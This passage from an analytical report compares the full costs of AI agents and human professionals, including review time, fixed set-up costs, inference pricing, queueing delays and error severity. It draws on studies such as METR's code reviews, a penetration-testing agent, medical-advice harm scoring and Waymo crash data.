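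These changes still had some value. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to finish one, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours (78 minutes) to do the tasks from scratch. A change that passed would therefore save up to about 52 minutes, less the time spent writing the request and finding out what was wrong. GDPval's formula, which assumes that an expert redoes every failed deliverable, would greatly understate the time saved here. However, the repair times are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and only four changes had passed.

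In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 code changes by five AI models. The changes were for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults described earlier, and had passed its automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written the code. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency.

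METR made this adjustment because the maintainers also rejected many changes written by people. They accepted only 68 per cent of the original human changes they reviewed, although all of them had been merged into the real project years before. METR therefore treats 68 per cent as the maximum, so if maintainers accept 34 per cent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 50 per cent.

The models got a single attempt and no comments, which put them at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise code after a review. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later ones may do better. SWE-bench Verified has also become a poor measure of progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended dropping it because material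 from the test had increasingly entered models' training. An employer should not assume the one-half figure holds for today's agents, but should still count accepted changes separately from changes that pass the tests.

### Work passed on to colleagues

When a worker forwards an agent's draft without checking it, the worker's records show the time saved, but the time spent dealing with the draft's flaws appears in someone else's records. Researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab call such drafts "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 per cent of 1,150 American desk workers had received some in the previous month, and each case took 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. Some 53 per cent admitted sending it at least occasionally.

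Most low-quality AI-generated work stays within the company. Fortune (2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, 18 per cent came from people the respondents managed, and 16 per cent came from managers. Using the respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated its cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

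The $9 million greatly overstates the cost AI added, because recipients would also have spent time on work their colleagues wrote themselves. BetterUp's Alex Liebscher told the accountancy publication AB magazine that the two hours were about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender had not used AI. Counting only those 20 minutes reduces the cost to about $32 a month per affected employee and about $1.5 million a year for the company. Even this figure depends on recipients recognising AI-generated work and guessing how long they would have spent on a version without AI.

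The business software company Workday surveyed 3,200 employees. Quartz reports that 85 per cent of them said AI saved them between one and seven hours a week, and that they lost about 37 per cent of this to correcting and rewriting its output. Someone who saves five hours would keep a little over three, so most of the gain remains, although Workday (2026) announced the result under a heading about companies "leaving AI gains on the table". The employees estimated both the savings and the losses themselves, and METR's developers had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

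METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produce with AI, rather than how much faster they work. People use AI for extra tasks, such as building an interactive dashboard, that may count as many hours saved without being worth much. The respondents reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. These figures are also self-reported, so the survey cannot show whether the gains remain after the AI's work is checked and corrected.

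Software companies also have records that don't depend on anyone's memory. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers became more productive, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than productivity did. O'Reilly cites a similar pattern in 28 million automated runs on CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code. Overall activity rose 59 per cent, but the median team got 7 per cent less work into the main version of its software.

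These figures suggest that work is accumulating at the review stage, but they compare growth rates rather than hours. If a developer spends 30 hours a week writing code and 3 hours reviewing it, cutting writing time by 10 per cent would save 3 hours, while increasing reviewing time by 50 per cent would add only 1.5. Teams that adopted AI quickly may also have changed in other ways, and because AI use wasn't randomly assigned, the effect of those changes can't be separated from the effect of AI.

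### Human work needs checking too

Defenders of the large speed ratios can fairly object that critics count review against the agent but not against the professional. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human code they were shown, and most of the time BetterUp's respondents spent on workslop would apparently have gone into the same work without AI. A fair comparison subtracts the review that human work would have needed anyway. For GPT-5 on GDPval, that correction raised the gain only slightly.

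Agents often add a layer of checking. Developers who write code by hand already understand it when they submit it to a colleague, but those who use an agent have to read its code first, and the colleague still reviews it afterwards. In METR's first trial, colleagues reviewed code written with and without AI, so the 9 per cent of time spent on AI output was additional.

People seem to check AI work at least as carefully as their colleagues' work. BetaNews' *Almost 40 percent of AI time savings lost to fixing low-quality output* reports that 77 per cent of daily AI users in Workday's survey said they do so. An employer can learn little from this about how many extra minutes the checking takes. To find out, the employer would have to time reviews of both AI and human work, ideally without telling reviewers which is which.

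### Can tests, samples and AI reviewers make checking cheaper?

Automated tests save the most time when work fails them. In METR's larger study, maintainers looked again at a small set of code changes that had failed the tests. These were attempts to fix 27 faults, and only one fault had a valid fix. A company could therefore send most failed changes straight back to the agent without anyone reading them. Someone still has to read the changes that pass, because maintainers would have rejected about half of them, some for poor style and others because they did not fix the fault or broke other code. Much office work has no equivalent of a test, except for mechanical checks such as whether the totals in a spreadsheet add up.

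Another way to save time is to review only a sample. In its 2026 guide *Where AI agents pay off*, McKinsey expects specialists to review just 10 to 20 per cent of runs when banks use agents to open customer accounts. For a banking agent on a customer service task, it estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable cost (the cost that rises with each run) and inference 20 to 25 per cent.

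Suppose an average run costs $4, of which $1 is inference and $3 is oversight. If specialists review 15 per cent of runs, each review costs $20. Reviewing every run would raise the average cost from $4 to $21. Quoting only the inference cost therefore omits three quarters of the variable cost when 15 per cent of runs are reviewed, and over 95 per cent when all of them are.

An agent can still save money when oversight costs are high. McKinsey estimates that the full cost of opening an account could fall from $50–$150 per customer to $10–$30. The consultancy based these estimates on its own client work and benchmarks, and its guide gives no sample size or error rate. The balance of costs also differs for other tasks. Writing code, for example, uses much more computing.

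Sampling also leaves most errors in place. If 2 per cent of runs contain an error and specialists catch every error in a random 15 per cent of runs, 1.7 per cent of all runs still go out with an error. A random sample is mainly useful for measuring the error rate, which a reviewer needs in order to decide how much to check. A bank can catch more errors for the same money by reviewing the riskiest cases, but it can't then assume that the error rate in those cases is typical of the rest.

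AI reviewers are cheap enough to read everything. Lijo's 540 test sessions would have cost $9.27 at list prices, or less than 2 cents each. A professional paid $60 an hour costs a dollar a minute. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model wrote 20 briefs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them, finding nothing to correct. This cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone. The extra cost hardly matters at these prices, but the delay might matter to a team with a tight deadline.

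Whether an AI reviewer is good enough depends on the work. Lijo's reviewer could compare each figure with an exact source, and it caught every planted error when it checked all nine lines. The AI grader for the Remote Labor Index had to judge designs and 3D models, and it passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. An employer can reasonably let an AI model check figures against filings if the employer gives the model a realistic error rate or tells it to check every line. An employer that relied on a grader like the Remote Labor Index's for work that needs professional judgement could send clients a lot of work they would reject.

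## Which costs of running an agent, or of employing a person, are left off the bill?

In the invented example, the agent's deliverable costs $3 in inference, and people spend 162 minutes checking it, correcting it and dealing with errors that the checks missed. At $60 an hour, their time brings the total to $165, compared with $360 for a professional working by hand. But the $165 leaves out the cost of any further attempts by the agent and of connecting it to the firm's systems.

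### The agent's bill

The table adds the missing items, again with invented amounts.

| Item | How it arises | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | One attempt at each task | $3 per task |
| Repeated attempts | Half an extra attempt per task on average | $1.50 per task |
| A second agent that checks the work | $1.50 for each of 1.5 attempts | $2.25 per task |
| Monitoring | Keeping and scanning records of what the agent did | $1.25 per task |
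| People's time | 162 minutes | $162 per task |
| Set-up and integration | $40,000, spread over two years | $20,000 a year |
| Retesting after a model change | $9,000, twice a year | $18,000 a year |

Set-up includes giving the agent access to the right files and programs, writing its standing instructions and collecting tasks to test it on. The firm has to repeat the tests when it moves to a new model, which may fail on work the old one handled. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 2 per cent of deliverables are unusable, the firm needs about 150 test tasks with no failures, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. If each task takes an hour to check, at $60 an hour, the checking costs $9,000.

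The technical costs per task rise from $3 to $8, which cuts the naive cost ratio from 120 to 45 but adds only $5 to a task that already cost $165. The fixed costs of $38,000 a year can matter far more. For a firm with N tasks a year, the cost of each task in dollars is

170 + 38,000 / N

| Tasks a year | Cost per task with the agent | Cost by hand | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $930 | $360 | 0.39 |
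| 100 | $550 | $360 | 0.65 |
| 200 | $360 | $360 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | $208 | $360 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | $174 | $360 | 2.1 |

A bank with 10,000 such tasks could truthfully report that the agent halved its costs, but the same agent would more than double the costs of an office with 50.

Thompson's group at MIT found a similar effect in computer vision when it studied about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 US occupations. At the prices of the day, automation would have paid off only for tasks that made up 23 per cent of the wages paid for visual tasks. Thompson and Saccocio give the example of a system that spots spoiled ingredients. It costs about as much to build for a corner bakery as for a factory that makes over 70 million loaves a year, but only the factory saves enough labour to pay for it.

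According to the paper, general-purpose language models are far cheaper to start using than custom vision systems. An employee who pastes a document into a chat window has almost no fixed costs and can save money on the first task. An agent that has to work inside a firm's own accounting software still needs integration and testing.

### $18.21 an hour, $59 an hour or $125,034 a year

Lin, Jones and colleagues had ten security professionals and several AI agents test a university network of about 8,000 devices (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2025). In penetration testing, the owner of a network has someone look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS and ran it once with GPT-5 alone and once with a mixture of models from several companies.

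The GPT-5 version cost $18.21 an hour and the mixed version $59. Lin and colleagues calculated that running them 40 hours a week all year would cost $37,876 and $122,720. They compared these totals with the average US penetration tester's salary of $125,034. By this measure, the GPT-5 version costs less than a third as much as a person, and the mixed version costs about the same.

Hourly rates are a poor basis for the comparison because ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.8 on average, so an hour of its work is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Some of its reports were also false. The network's owner is paying for valid findings, so the cost per valid finding is more useful. The next table gives this cost, calculated from the published number of reports and the share that were valid, with ten hours billed for everyone.

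| | Professionals, average of ten | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | ARTEMIS, mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $60 (salary only) | $18.21 | $59 |
| Reports | 7.1 | 11 | 11 |
| False reports | 0.2 | 5 | 2 |
| Valid findings | 6.9 | 6 | 9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $87 | $30 | $66 |
| The same, with $60 of checking per report | $149 | $140 | $139 |

Two of the professionals' 71 reports were false, compared with seven of the 22 from the two ARTEMIS runs. Someone has to investigate each report before acting on it. If each check takes an hour at $60, the costs per valid finding for the professionals and the two ARTEMIS runs are within $10 of one another, although their hourly rates differ by a factor of more than three. The hour is an assumption, and with quicker checks the GPT-5 version would keep more of its cost advantage.

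Lin and colleagues say the GPT-5 version achieved "similar vulnerability counts" at about a quarter of the mixed version's cost. Both versions submitted the same number of reports, but the GPT-5 version had only six valid findings, while the mixed version had nine. The GPT-5 version's total bill was $291.47, which is nearer a third of the mixed version's $944.07.

Those bills cover 16 hours of running, but the researchers scored only the first ten. The table includes only ten hours' share of each bill, on the assumption that the agents spent money at a steady rate. Charging for all 16 hours raises the cost per valid finding to $49 for the GPT-5 version and $105 for the mixed one, before any checking. The mixed version's cost is then higher than the professionals' $87. This probably overstates the agents' costs, since a buyer could have stopped the run after ten hours.

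The bills also leave out the people who watched the agents. A member of the research team followed each session and could stop it, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Adding one observer at $25 an hour would raise the two costs in the table's fifth row from $30 to $72 and from $66 to $93. The agents never went outside the permitted area, but this study doesn't show whether a firm could safely do without the observer. The cost of building ARTEMIS is missing too, but the researchers published the code, so later users would pay only for their own set-up.

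The professionals also varied widely around the average. Each made between 3 and 13 valid findings. At the same hourly salary, that works out to $200 per finding for the professional with the fewest and $46 for the one with the most. The two best were therefore cheaper per finding than the mixed version of ARTEMIS. The agents' figures could also have been quite different, because each version was run only once. Two fewer valid findings would have raised the GPT-5 version's cost per finding from $30 to $46.

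A count of findings ignores that some were more useful than others. Eight of the ten professionals found the same serious weakness, which ARTEMIS missed, but the mixed version still beat nine of the ten on the researchers' own severity score. The professionals' 69 valid findings also covered only 49 different weaknesses, so a second tester adds fewer new weaknesses than the first, and a second run of the same agent may add even fewer.

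### What an employee costs

The salary of $125,034 works out to $60 an hour, but Lin and colleagues paid each participant a flat $2,000. For ten hours' work, that is $200 an hour, or $290 per valid finding. Using this fee for a short engagement instead of an employee's salary more than triples the professionals' cost per finding.

An employer also pays much more than the salary. The amounts below are invented, apart from the rounded salary.

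| Cost of one tester | Per year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $125,000 |
| Payroll taxes and benefits | $37,500 |
| Recruitment and training, $40,000 over four years | $10,000 |
| Equipment, software and office | $12,500 |
| Share of a manager's time | $25,000 |
| Total | $210,000 |

The employer pays for 2,080 hours a year. If holidays, sickness and training take up 280, and meetings and gaps between assignments another 400, the tester spends 1,400 hours testing. Each of those hours costs $150, and a valid finding costs about $217 instead of $87. A comparison based on salary alone would make human testing look much cheaper than it is. The firm pays for an agent's inference only while the agent is running.

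Full employment cost is the right figure when a firm is deciding whether to hire someone. It should include the manager's $25,000 only if the manager would have less to do with an agent instead, since somebody has to manage the agent too. If the firm keeps the tester and gives the agent some of the work, it still pays the whole $210,000 and gains whatever the tester does with the free hours. A tester with nothing else to do next week could do the job at almost no extra cost, while the agent would add $182 or $590 for ten hours.

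Higher labour costs also reduce the volume of work at which an agent pays off. If people in the first example cost $120 an hour instead of $60, and the set-up price stays the same, each task costs $720 by hand and $332 with the assisted workflow, before fixed costs. The cost of retesting doubles to $36,000 a year, but the firm breaks even at about 144 tasks instead of 200.

Hourly figures are especially misleading for occasional work. A company that tests its network for two weeks a year needs 80 hours of testing, which would cost about $1,460 with the GPT-5 version. The company would not hire a full-time tester for this, so it should compare the $1,460 with a contractor's quote, which would be $16,000 at the $200 an hour the participants received.

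### When inference costs as much as staff

Inference makes up about 2 per cent of the cost of the invented task. But some teams already spend more on computing than on people, including Bryan Catanzaro's at Nvidia, as he said in April 2026. Landymore cites other cases, including a software engineer in Stockholm who thinks he spends more than his salary on Claude, and Uber engineers who had already used up the company's AI budget for the year. He also describes tech workers competing to use the most text, so some of this spending may be mostly waste, and none of the examples includes a count of finished work.

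Across OpenAI's research staff, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At that rate, 250 working days would cost $600,000. The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, which suggests roughly $53 per hour of running time, though this divides a median cost by an average running time. Some of that money went on failed tasks, because agents completed only 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

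List prices overstate what OpenAI itself pays to run its models, since they presumably include a profit margin. But when OpenAI has no spare capacity, its own use takes computers that could have served paying customers, so the list price is a reasonable measure of what it gives up. The researchers seem to value the agents highly, as the median respondent in a survey of 101 people would trade 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. However, the question was hypothetical, and the respondents don't pay for the agents themselves.

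Inference costs can also rise much faster than the length of the task. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (December 2025), uses a METR chart to estimate what several models cost per hour of human work replaced. For tasks at which a model succeeds half the time, Ord divides the cost of an attempt by the hours a person would need. At their cheapest, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. Some cost far more near the limit of their abilities.

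The next table converts his hourly figures into cost per success. At a 50 per cent success rate, a firm needs two attempts on average.

| Model and task length | "Hourly" cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per success | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $20 | $90 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $480 | $240 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $1,050 | $180 |

These amounts are probably much too high. Ord warns that METR estimated OpenAI's prices from those of an older model, and that the true costs may be several times lower. At a quarter of the price, a success on a two-hour task would cost $120 with GPT-5, half as much as with the engineer, while o3 would still cost more than the engineer. The chart also shows how well each model does under a given spending limit, and an agent that finishes early spends less than the limit, so a typical attempt could be far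 cheaper still.

The models are old now, and Ord's evidence is too weak to show that agents cost more than engineers. It is better evidence against extrapolating costs from short tasks to longer ones. Paying a person for an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as for a one-hour task, but an agent close to its limit may need a much larger budget for a slightly longer task. A firm that measured an agent's cost on 45-minute tasks should measure it again before giving the agent two-hour tasks.

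### Falling prices and growing bills

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They estimate that this cost falls by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, o3 scored 75 per cent on a set of PhD-level science questions at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score at $0.0004 a question.

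The cost of a given level of ability falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66 per cent a quarter, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. A buyer who always wants the newest model keeps paying that premium.

Bills can grow even when prices fall, because total spending also depends on which model people choose and how much they use it. Fortune (2026) reported that the median OpenAI researcher was using just over $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026. The October figure of $2,400 was about four times as high, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If prices for the same performance were falling by 47 per cent a quarter, they would have dropped by about a third in those two months. Researchers who kept to the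 same level of performance would then have needed to use six times as much AI to quadruple their spending. They could also have reached $2,400 with a smaller increase in use by moving to more expensive models and longer runs.

Spending more on inference can be sensible. Suppose the firm in the invented example switches to a stronger model that makes several attempts and picks the best, which raises its spending from $8 to $17 per task. With the old model, a professional has to redo one task in nine, which takes 40 minutes per task when averaged over all tasks. If the new model reduces that to one in twelve, the average drops to 30 minutes. At $60 an hour, the firm saves $10 per task in labor, which is more than the extra $9 it spends on the model.

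Falling inference prices may do little to reduce the total cost. If inference became free, the firm's cost per task before fixed costs would drop from $170 to about $163, because monitoring and people's time would remain. The effect would be larger in the ARTEMIS study, where ten hours of the mixed version would cost $45 at a thirteenth of the price. With an hour's checking per report, a valid finding would then cost $78 instead of $139, and nearly all of the $78 would be for checking. This estimate assumes that prices for long agent runs fall as fast as prices for benchmark questions. Roodman and Bye did not measure whether they do, and they call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

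### When does a faster agent shorten the wait?

Speed has hidden costs too, because work often spends more time waiting for someone than being done. Suppose a team submits 8 drafts a day to a manager who can approve 10. If drafts arrive at random and take varying times to read, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time until approval:

time in days = 1 / (drafts the manager can approve per day − drafts that arrive per day)

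At 8 drafts a day, approval takes an average of half a working day, or four hours. Suppose the team then starts using agents, which cut the time to prepare a draft from 6 hours to 2.5, and submits 9.5 drafts a day. Approval now takes two working days on average, so a client who used to wait 10 working hours for an approved draft waits 18.5, even though the team prepares each draft more than twice as fast. If the team submits 16 drafts a day and only 10 can be approved, the queue grows by 6 a day. After 20 working days, 120 drafts are waiting, and a new one takes 12 working days to reach the front.

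The team could avoid this by submitting the same 8 drafts a day and using the free time for something else. The client would then wait 6.5 hours instead of 10. Adding a second manager would also help, but that manager's salary should be counted as a cost of running the agent.

Running agents in parallel has a similar limit. One professional needs 48 hours to write eight reports by hand. Eight agents can draft them all in six minutes, but each report still takes 150 minutes of the professional's time, or 20 hours in total. That is 2.4 times as fast, the same gain as for one report with one agent. Parallel work shortens the wait much more when runs are long and need little human time. If each run takes eight hours and needs half an hour of human time, eight runs take 64 hours in sequence but only eight in parallel, and the professional spends four hours on instructions and checks.

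An agent that works overnight can deliver sooner than a person even if it takes longer to do the task. Suppose a request arrives at 5 p.m. A professional who starts at 9 the next morning and needs six hours finishes at 3 p.m. An agent that needs eight hours finishes at 1 a.m., and if someone spends an hour checking its work from 9 a.m., the client gets it at 10 a.m., five hours earlier. But if the agent stops at 6 p.m. to ask for permission to open a file and nobody answers until 9 the next morning, it finishes at 4 p.m. and the checked work is ready at 5 p.m., two hours after the professional would have finished.

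OpenAI researchers now routinely run agents for long periods and in parallel. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of them averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, and that total agent running time per researcher had grown elevenfold. Progress in AI research has sped up much less, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated that improvement on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times the historical rate. METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no controlled experiment to confirm this.

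## How should errors of different severity be weighed?

The earlier invented examples use the same figure, 600 minutes, for every escaped error, but real errors vary widely in severity. A misspelt name and a wrong tax figure each count as one error, so an AI agent and a human professional can have equal error rates even when one's errors do much more damage.

To compare the damage, an employer can multiply the frequency of each kind of error by its cost and add up the results:

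expected loss per task = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Here f is the average number of escaped errors of one kind per task, and c is the average cost of such an error. In this hypothetical example, professionals and an agent each produce 1,000 client reports.

| Kind of escaped error | Cost of each | Professionals | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling or layout | $20 | 40 | 10 |
| Wrong figure, noticed by the client | $500 | 19 | 14 |
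| Wrong figure, acted on by the client | $20,000 | 1 | 6 |
| All errors | | 60 | 30 |
| Expected loss per report | | $30 | $127 |

The agent makes half as many errors as the human, but its errors do four times as much damage in total. Even if it saves $80 of labour per report, using it loses $17 per report overall.

The $20,000 is a guess, but the professionals do less damage as long as the worst kind of error costs more than $620. The frequencies are a bigger problem, because the costliest errors are often the rarest. In a trial of 100 reports, the agent has a 55 per cent chance of making no error of the worst kind. If it makes none, the firm would probably conclude that the agent does less damage than its staff.

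### The break-even error cost

Employers often don't know what an error costs. Lijo therefore calculates the cost at which the decision would change:

break-even error cost = time saved per task / added rate of escaped errors

If an agent saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using if each of those errors takes less than 600 minutes (18 / 0.03) to deal with. The test reverses for an agent that is slower but more accurate. If it adds 10 minutes per task and prevents two errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using only if an error takes more than 500 minutes (10 / 0.02) to deal with. Health economists use the same kind of ratio to decide whether a treatment's benefit justifies its price.

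Lijo applies the formula to an experiment from 2023. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. About half worked on product-development tasks that suited the model. The others used a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the answer.

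| Brand task | Correct | Average time | Break-even cost of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | – |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 47 minutes |

Consultants who had GPT-4 and the overview saved 11.5 minutes but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100, so they came out behind if each added wrong answer led to a loss worth more than about 47 minutes of work (11.5 / 0.245). A client who invests in the wrong brand will almost certainly lose more than that. The margin of error on the added wrong answers runs from about 14 to 35 per 100. With the time saving held fixed, that puts the break-even between 33 and 83 minutes, which is still very little for a strategic mistake.

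The experiment can't show how often AI is wrong, especially now, because its designers deliberately chose a task that GPT-4 would fail. According to One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post by one of the study's co-authors, they wanted a "wrong, but convincing, answer" and had trouble finding a suitable problem. On the product tasks, consultants with AI worked about 25 per cent faster and did better work. Those who also had the overview reached the last of 18 questions 18.8 minutes sooner. If a wrong brand recommendation lost the consultants eight hours, using AI on the brand task would lose them 106 minutes on average. They would need five or six sets of product tasks to recover that time, ignoring the gain in quality.

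The break-even figure also treats all errors alike. In the client reports example, the firm has to calculate a separate break-even for the worst errors, even though the agent is cheaper and makes fewer errors in total. The agent saves $80 per report but makes five more of the worst errors per 1,000 reports than professionals do. The break-even is therefore $80 / 0.005, or $16,000 per error, which is less than the $20,000 each one costs.

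### Medical advice graded by harm

Most medical tests of AI measure accuracy, but *First, do NOHARM*, a preprint by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), measured potential harm. It used 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, ten from each of ten specialties. The researchers compiled 4,249 possible actions for these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and had three physicians rate each one.

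The nine-point scale combined whether an action's benefit outweighs its harm with how badly the patient could be hurt if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it. An error counted as severe only if all three raters rated it severe. Otherwise it received a lower grade, so the published counts of severe errors are conservative.

The 31 AI models made at least one severe error in 9 to 22 per cent of cases. About 77 per cent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. Someone who checked only for false statements would miss these. Omissions are also why the models that gave only a few well-founded recommendations weren't the safest.

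Wu and colleagues used a policy of reassuring every patient and doing nothing else as a baseline. They conclude that it did more harm than any model, which is true if harm is measured by the share of cases with a severe error, about 29 per cent for doing nothing. But doing nothing produced 29 severe errors in total, while the two weakest models made about 40 each, concentrated in fewer cases. Whether those models are safer than doing nothing therefore depends on whether three severe errors in one case count as three or as one. The study's main safety score caps the harm in each case at one severe error.

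Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases, using web searches and medical references but no AI. The best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher on safety than the physicians, who scored 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. In each case, a generalist had asked a specialist for help. The physicians had no specialist to ask, so the comparison underestimates the care patients could get in practice.

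A revised version from 2026 tested newer models and four specialised clinical tools. The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for doing nothing. Omissions made up over 80 per cent of severe errors. The clinical tools, which look up medical sources before answering, did better as a group than the general models.

The revision also includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases. They used conventional resources for two, GPT-5.4 for two, and any resource they liked for two. Wu and colleagues report that AI assistance reduced harm. Adding all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the physicians' own plans would have scored higher than GPT-5.4 alone, so the physicians contributed something the model had left out. These percentages don't measure actual injuries, because the researchers graded written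 advice on selected cases.

### Fewer injuries, then a freeway ban

Driving differs greatly from office work, but police and insurers record the harm that driving errors cause people. The robotaxi company Waymo uses such records to compare its driverless cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human at the wheel.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
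|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state estimates of miles driven. It covers the same types of vehicle and road as Waymo's driving, in the same places (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*). Waymo also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a city.

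Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable because Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those rates may be too low.

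Waymo did this analysis itself, although it publishes the data and bases its method on peer-reviewed papers. The benchmark includes all ordinary drivers, even drunk and distracted ones, which makes it the right baseline for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace average driving. A city that wants to compare robotaxis with taxi drivers would need their crash rates, and Waymo says no suitable public data exist.

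The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles but only 35 per cent in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). On Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90 per cent. The institute probably counted a wider range of crashes, so both results can be correct, but a buyer who saw only one would get a very different impression of Waymo's safety in San Francisco.

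On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones and that one had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, its second such halt in California that year. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no car crashed, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

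The 82 per cent figure could not have revealed this problem. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them, and an incident without a crash or an injury would not have counted anyway. But a car that drives into a work zone could kill someone the next time. If expected loss is calculated only from past injuries, these incidents add nothing to it until somebody gets hurt.

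### What a severity score can miss

The work-zone incidents may also be one fault recurring across a fleet. If one human driver misreads traffic cones, other drivers are unaffected, but cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake.

Suppose a firm files 10,000 tax returns a year. Its accountants get 1 per cent of them wrong, and the errors are independent, so there are about 100 in a typical year and rarely more than 120. An agent makes no errors in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year it misreads a new rule and gets all 10,000 returns wrong. It also averages 100 errors a year, so if each error costs the same, the agent and the accountants have the same expected loss.

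The risks are nevertheless very different. A firm that ran a trial of 500 returns would almost certainly find some of the accountants' errors, but none of the agent's unless the trial fell in the bad year. Few firms could deal with 10,000 angry clients at once. But a single complaint might reveal the agent's error, and the firm could then correct all the returns with one fix, whereas it would have to find the accountants' 100 errors one by one. Shared errors are therefore worse when the damage is done before anyone notices, but they can be easier to correct when someone notices in time.

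A severity grade also doesn't measure how easily a reviewer could miss an error. In the consultants' experiment, graders who did not know the right answer rated each recommendation's coherence from 1 to 10.

| Recommendation | Average coherence |
|---|---|
| Wrong, without AI | 5.3 |
| Correct, without AI | 6.0 |
| Wrong, with AI | about 6.8 to 7.1 |

A client judging by the quality of the argument would have preferred the wrong recommendations written with AI to the correct ones written without it. The frequencies in the formula should therefore include only errors that reviewers miss. If obvious errors occur in 5 per cent of drafts and reviewers catch nine out of ten, 0.5 per cent of drafts go out with an obvious error. If convincing errors occur in 2 per cent of drafts and reviewers catch one in five, 1.6 per cent go out with a convincing error.

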